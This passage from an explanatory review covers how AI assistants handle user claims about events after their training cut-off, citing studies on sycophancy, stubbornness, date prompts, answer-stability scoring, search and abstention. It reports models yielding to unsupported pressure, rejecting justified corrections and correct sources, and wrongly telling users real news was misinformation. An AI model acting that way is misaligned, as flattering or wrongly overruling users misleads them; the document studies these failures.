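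Training a model to resist unsupported pressure can also make it less likely to accept justified corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, yielding fell by 33 percentage points on one fact-checking dataset, but justified corrections fell by 49 to 54 points. They then trained four models on both goals at once, with four datasets per model. The two abilities failed to improve together on one dataset for Llama-3.1, one for Gemma, two for Llama-3.2 and three for Qwen3, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores sycophancy and stubbornness separately on matched versions of each question, so an assistant cannot get a good score just by refusing to change its answers.

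### Checking before correcting

The simplest remedy is to give the assistant today's date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users on a Google forum report that the model got the date wrong in a developer tool but right in the Gemini app, which can look it up. Prompting advice for Gemini 3 Flash recommends stating the date and the model's cut-off. One sample instruction reads "Remember it is 2025 this year", which becomes wrong when the year ends, so the date should come from a clock. With the date, the assistant can infer that its knowledge is outdated, but not what has changed. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have measured how many wrong corrections the date prevents.

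Another approach is to check how stable the model's answers are. Sun and colleagues ask the model for the probability that a claim is true five times with the evidence and five times without it. For each set, they calculate

J = H(average p) − average H(p)

where p is the probability and H is its entropy in bits, a measure of uncertainty. If every run gives 0.9, J is 0. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, J is about 0.53. The method keeps the model's own answer only if that answer is clearly more stable than the one based on the evidence. In tests where half the evidence was false, it had the highest overall accuracy of the methods compared for four of six models. But accuracy ranged only from 57 to 63 percent, when guessing would give 50.

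Consistent answers are also poor evidence that a model is right about events after its cut-off, since an outdated model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong verdict in every run on 86 percent of the new events.

Giving a model room to reason can help when it already has the knowledge it needs. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the reply length a model is allowed affects whether it yields or corrects itself when challenged. With room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information could usefully prompt the model to recheck its answer. However, reasoning cannot give a model information about events after its training ended.

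An assistant with outdated knowledge needs a source to check a user's claim about newer events. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy in checking claims fell from 70 percent for material from before 2024 to 49 percent for later material. It also describes a case where web search let a model refute a false claim. Assistants' answers about Maduro also improved when they searched. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's results with new events show that a model can have the right source and still reject it.

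*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that a model with search results treated a lack of evidence for an event as evidence that it had not happened. Another model, which judged the videos by their content, labelled a real construction accident fake because the accident seemed improbable. Search results can also lead models to accept false claims. The British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several chatbots when they asked about false claims circulating online, even after publishing articles about those claims.

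An assistant can also ask where the user heard the news, much as some robots ask about gaps in their models. The answer would still need checking, because Shapira and colleagues found that most language models gave a user's report of a lookup result nearly as much weight as the result itself.

If the assistant cannot check, it can state the limits of its knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts this as a correct response to questions that need newer information, even if the assistant also offers an approximate answer with a disclaimer. Claude's first reply about Maduro came close to this, but it also stated that the capture had not happened as of its cut-off. A disclaimer does little good if the assistant still corrects the user. Perplexity mentioned that its information was from late 2025, but still blamed misinformation for the user's question. CJR argues that such replies could persuade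 people that they have been manipulated.

An assistant's wording also matters when it corrects false premises. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that models are less likely to correct a false premise when it comes as part of a routine task. One of its prompts asks for the advantages of Gemini 4.5 over GPT-6.5, neither of which existed when the paper appeared in May 2026. An assistant that denies they exist will be wrong once companies release models with those names, whereas saying it has no record of them and offering to search is a good answer either way.
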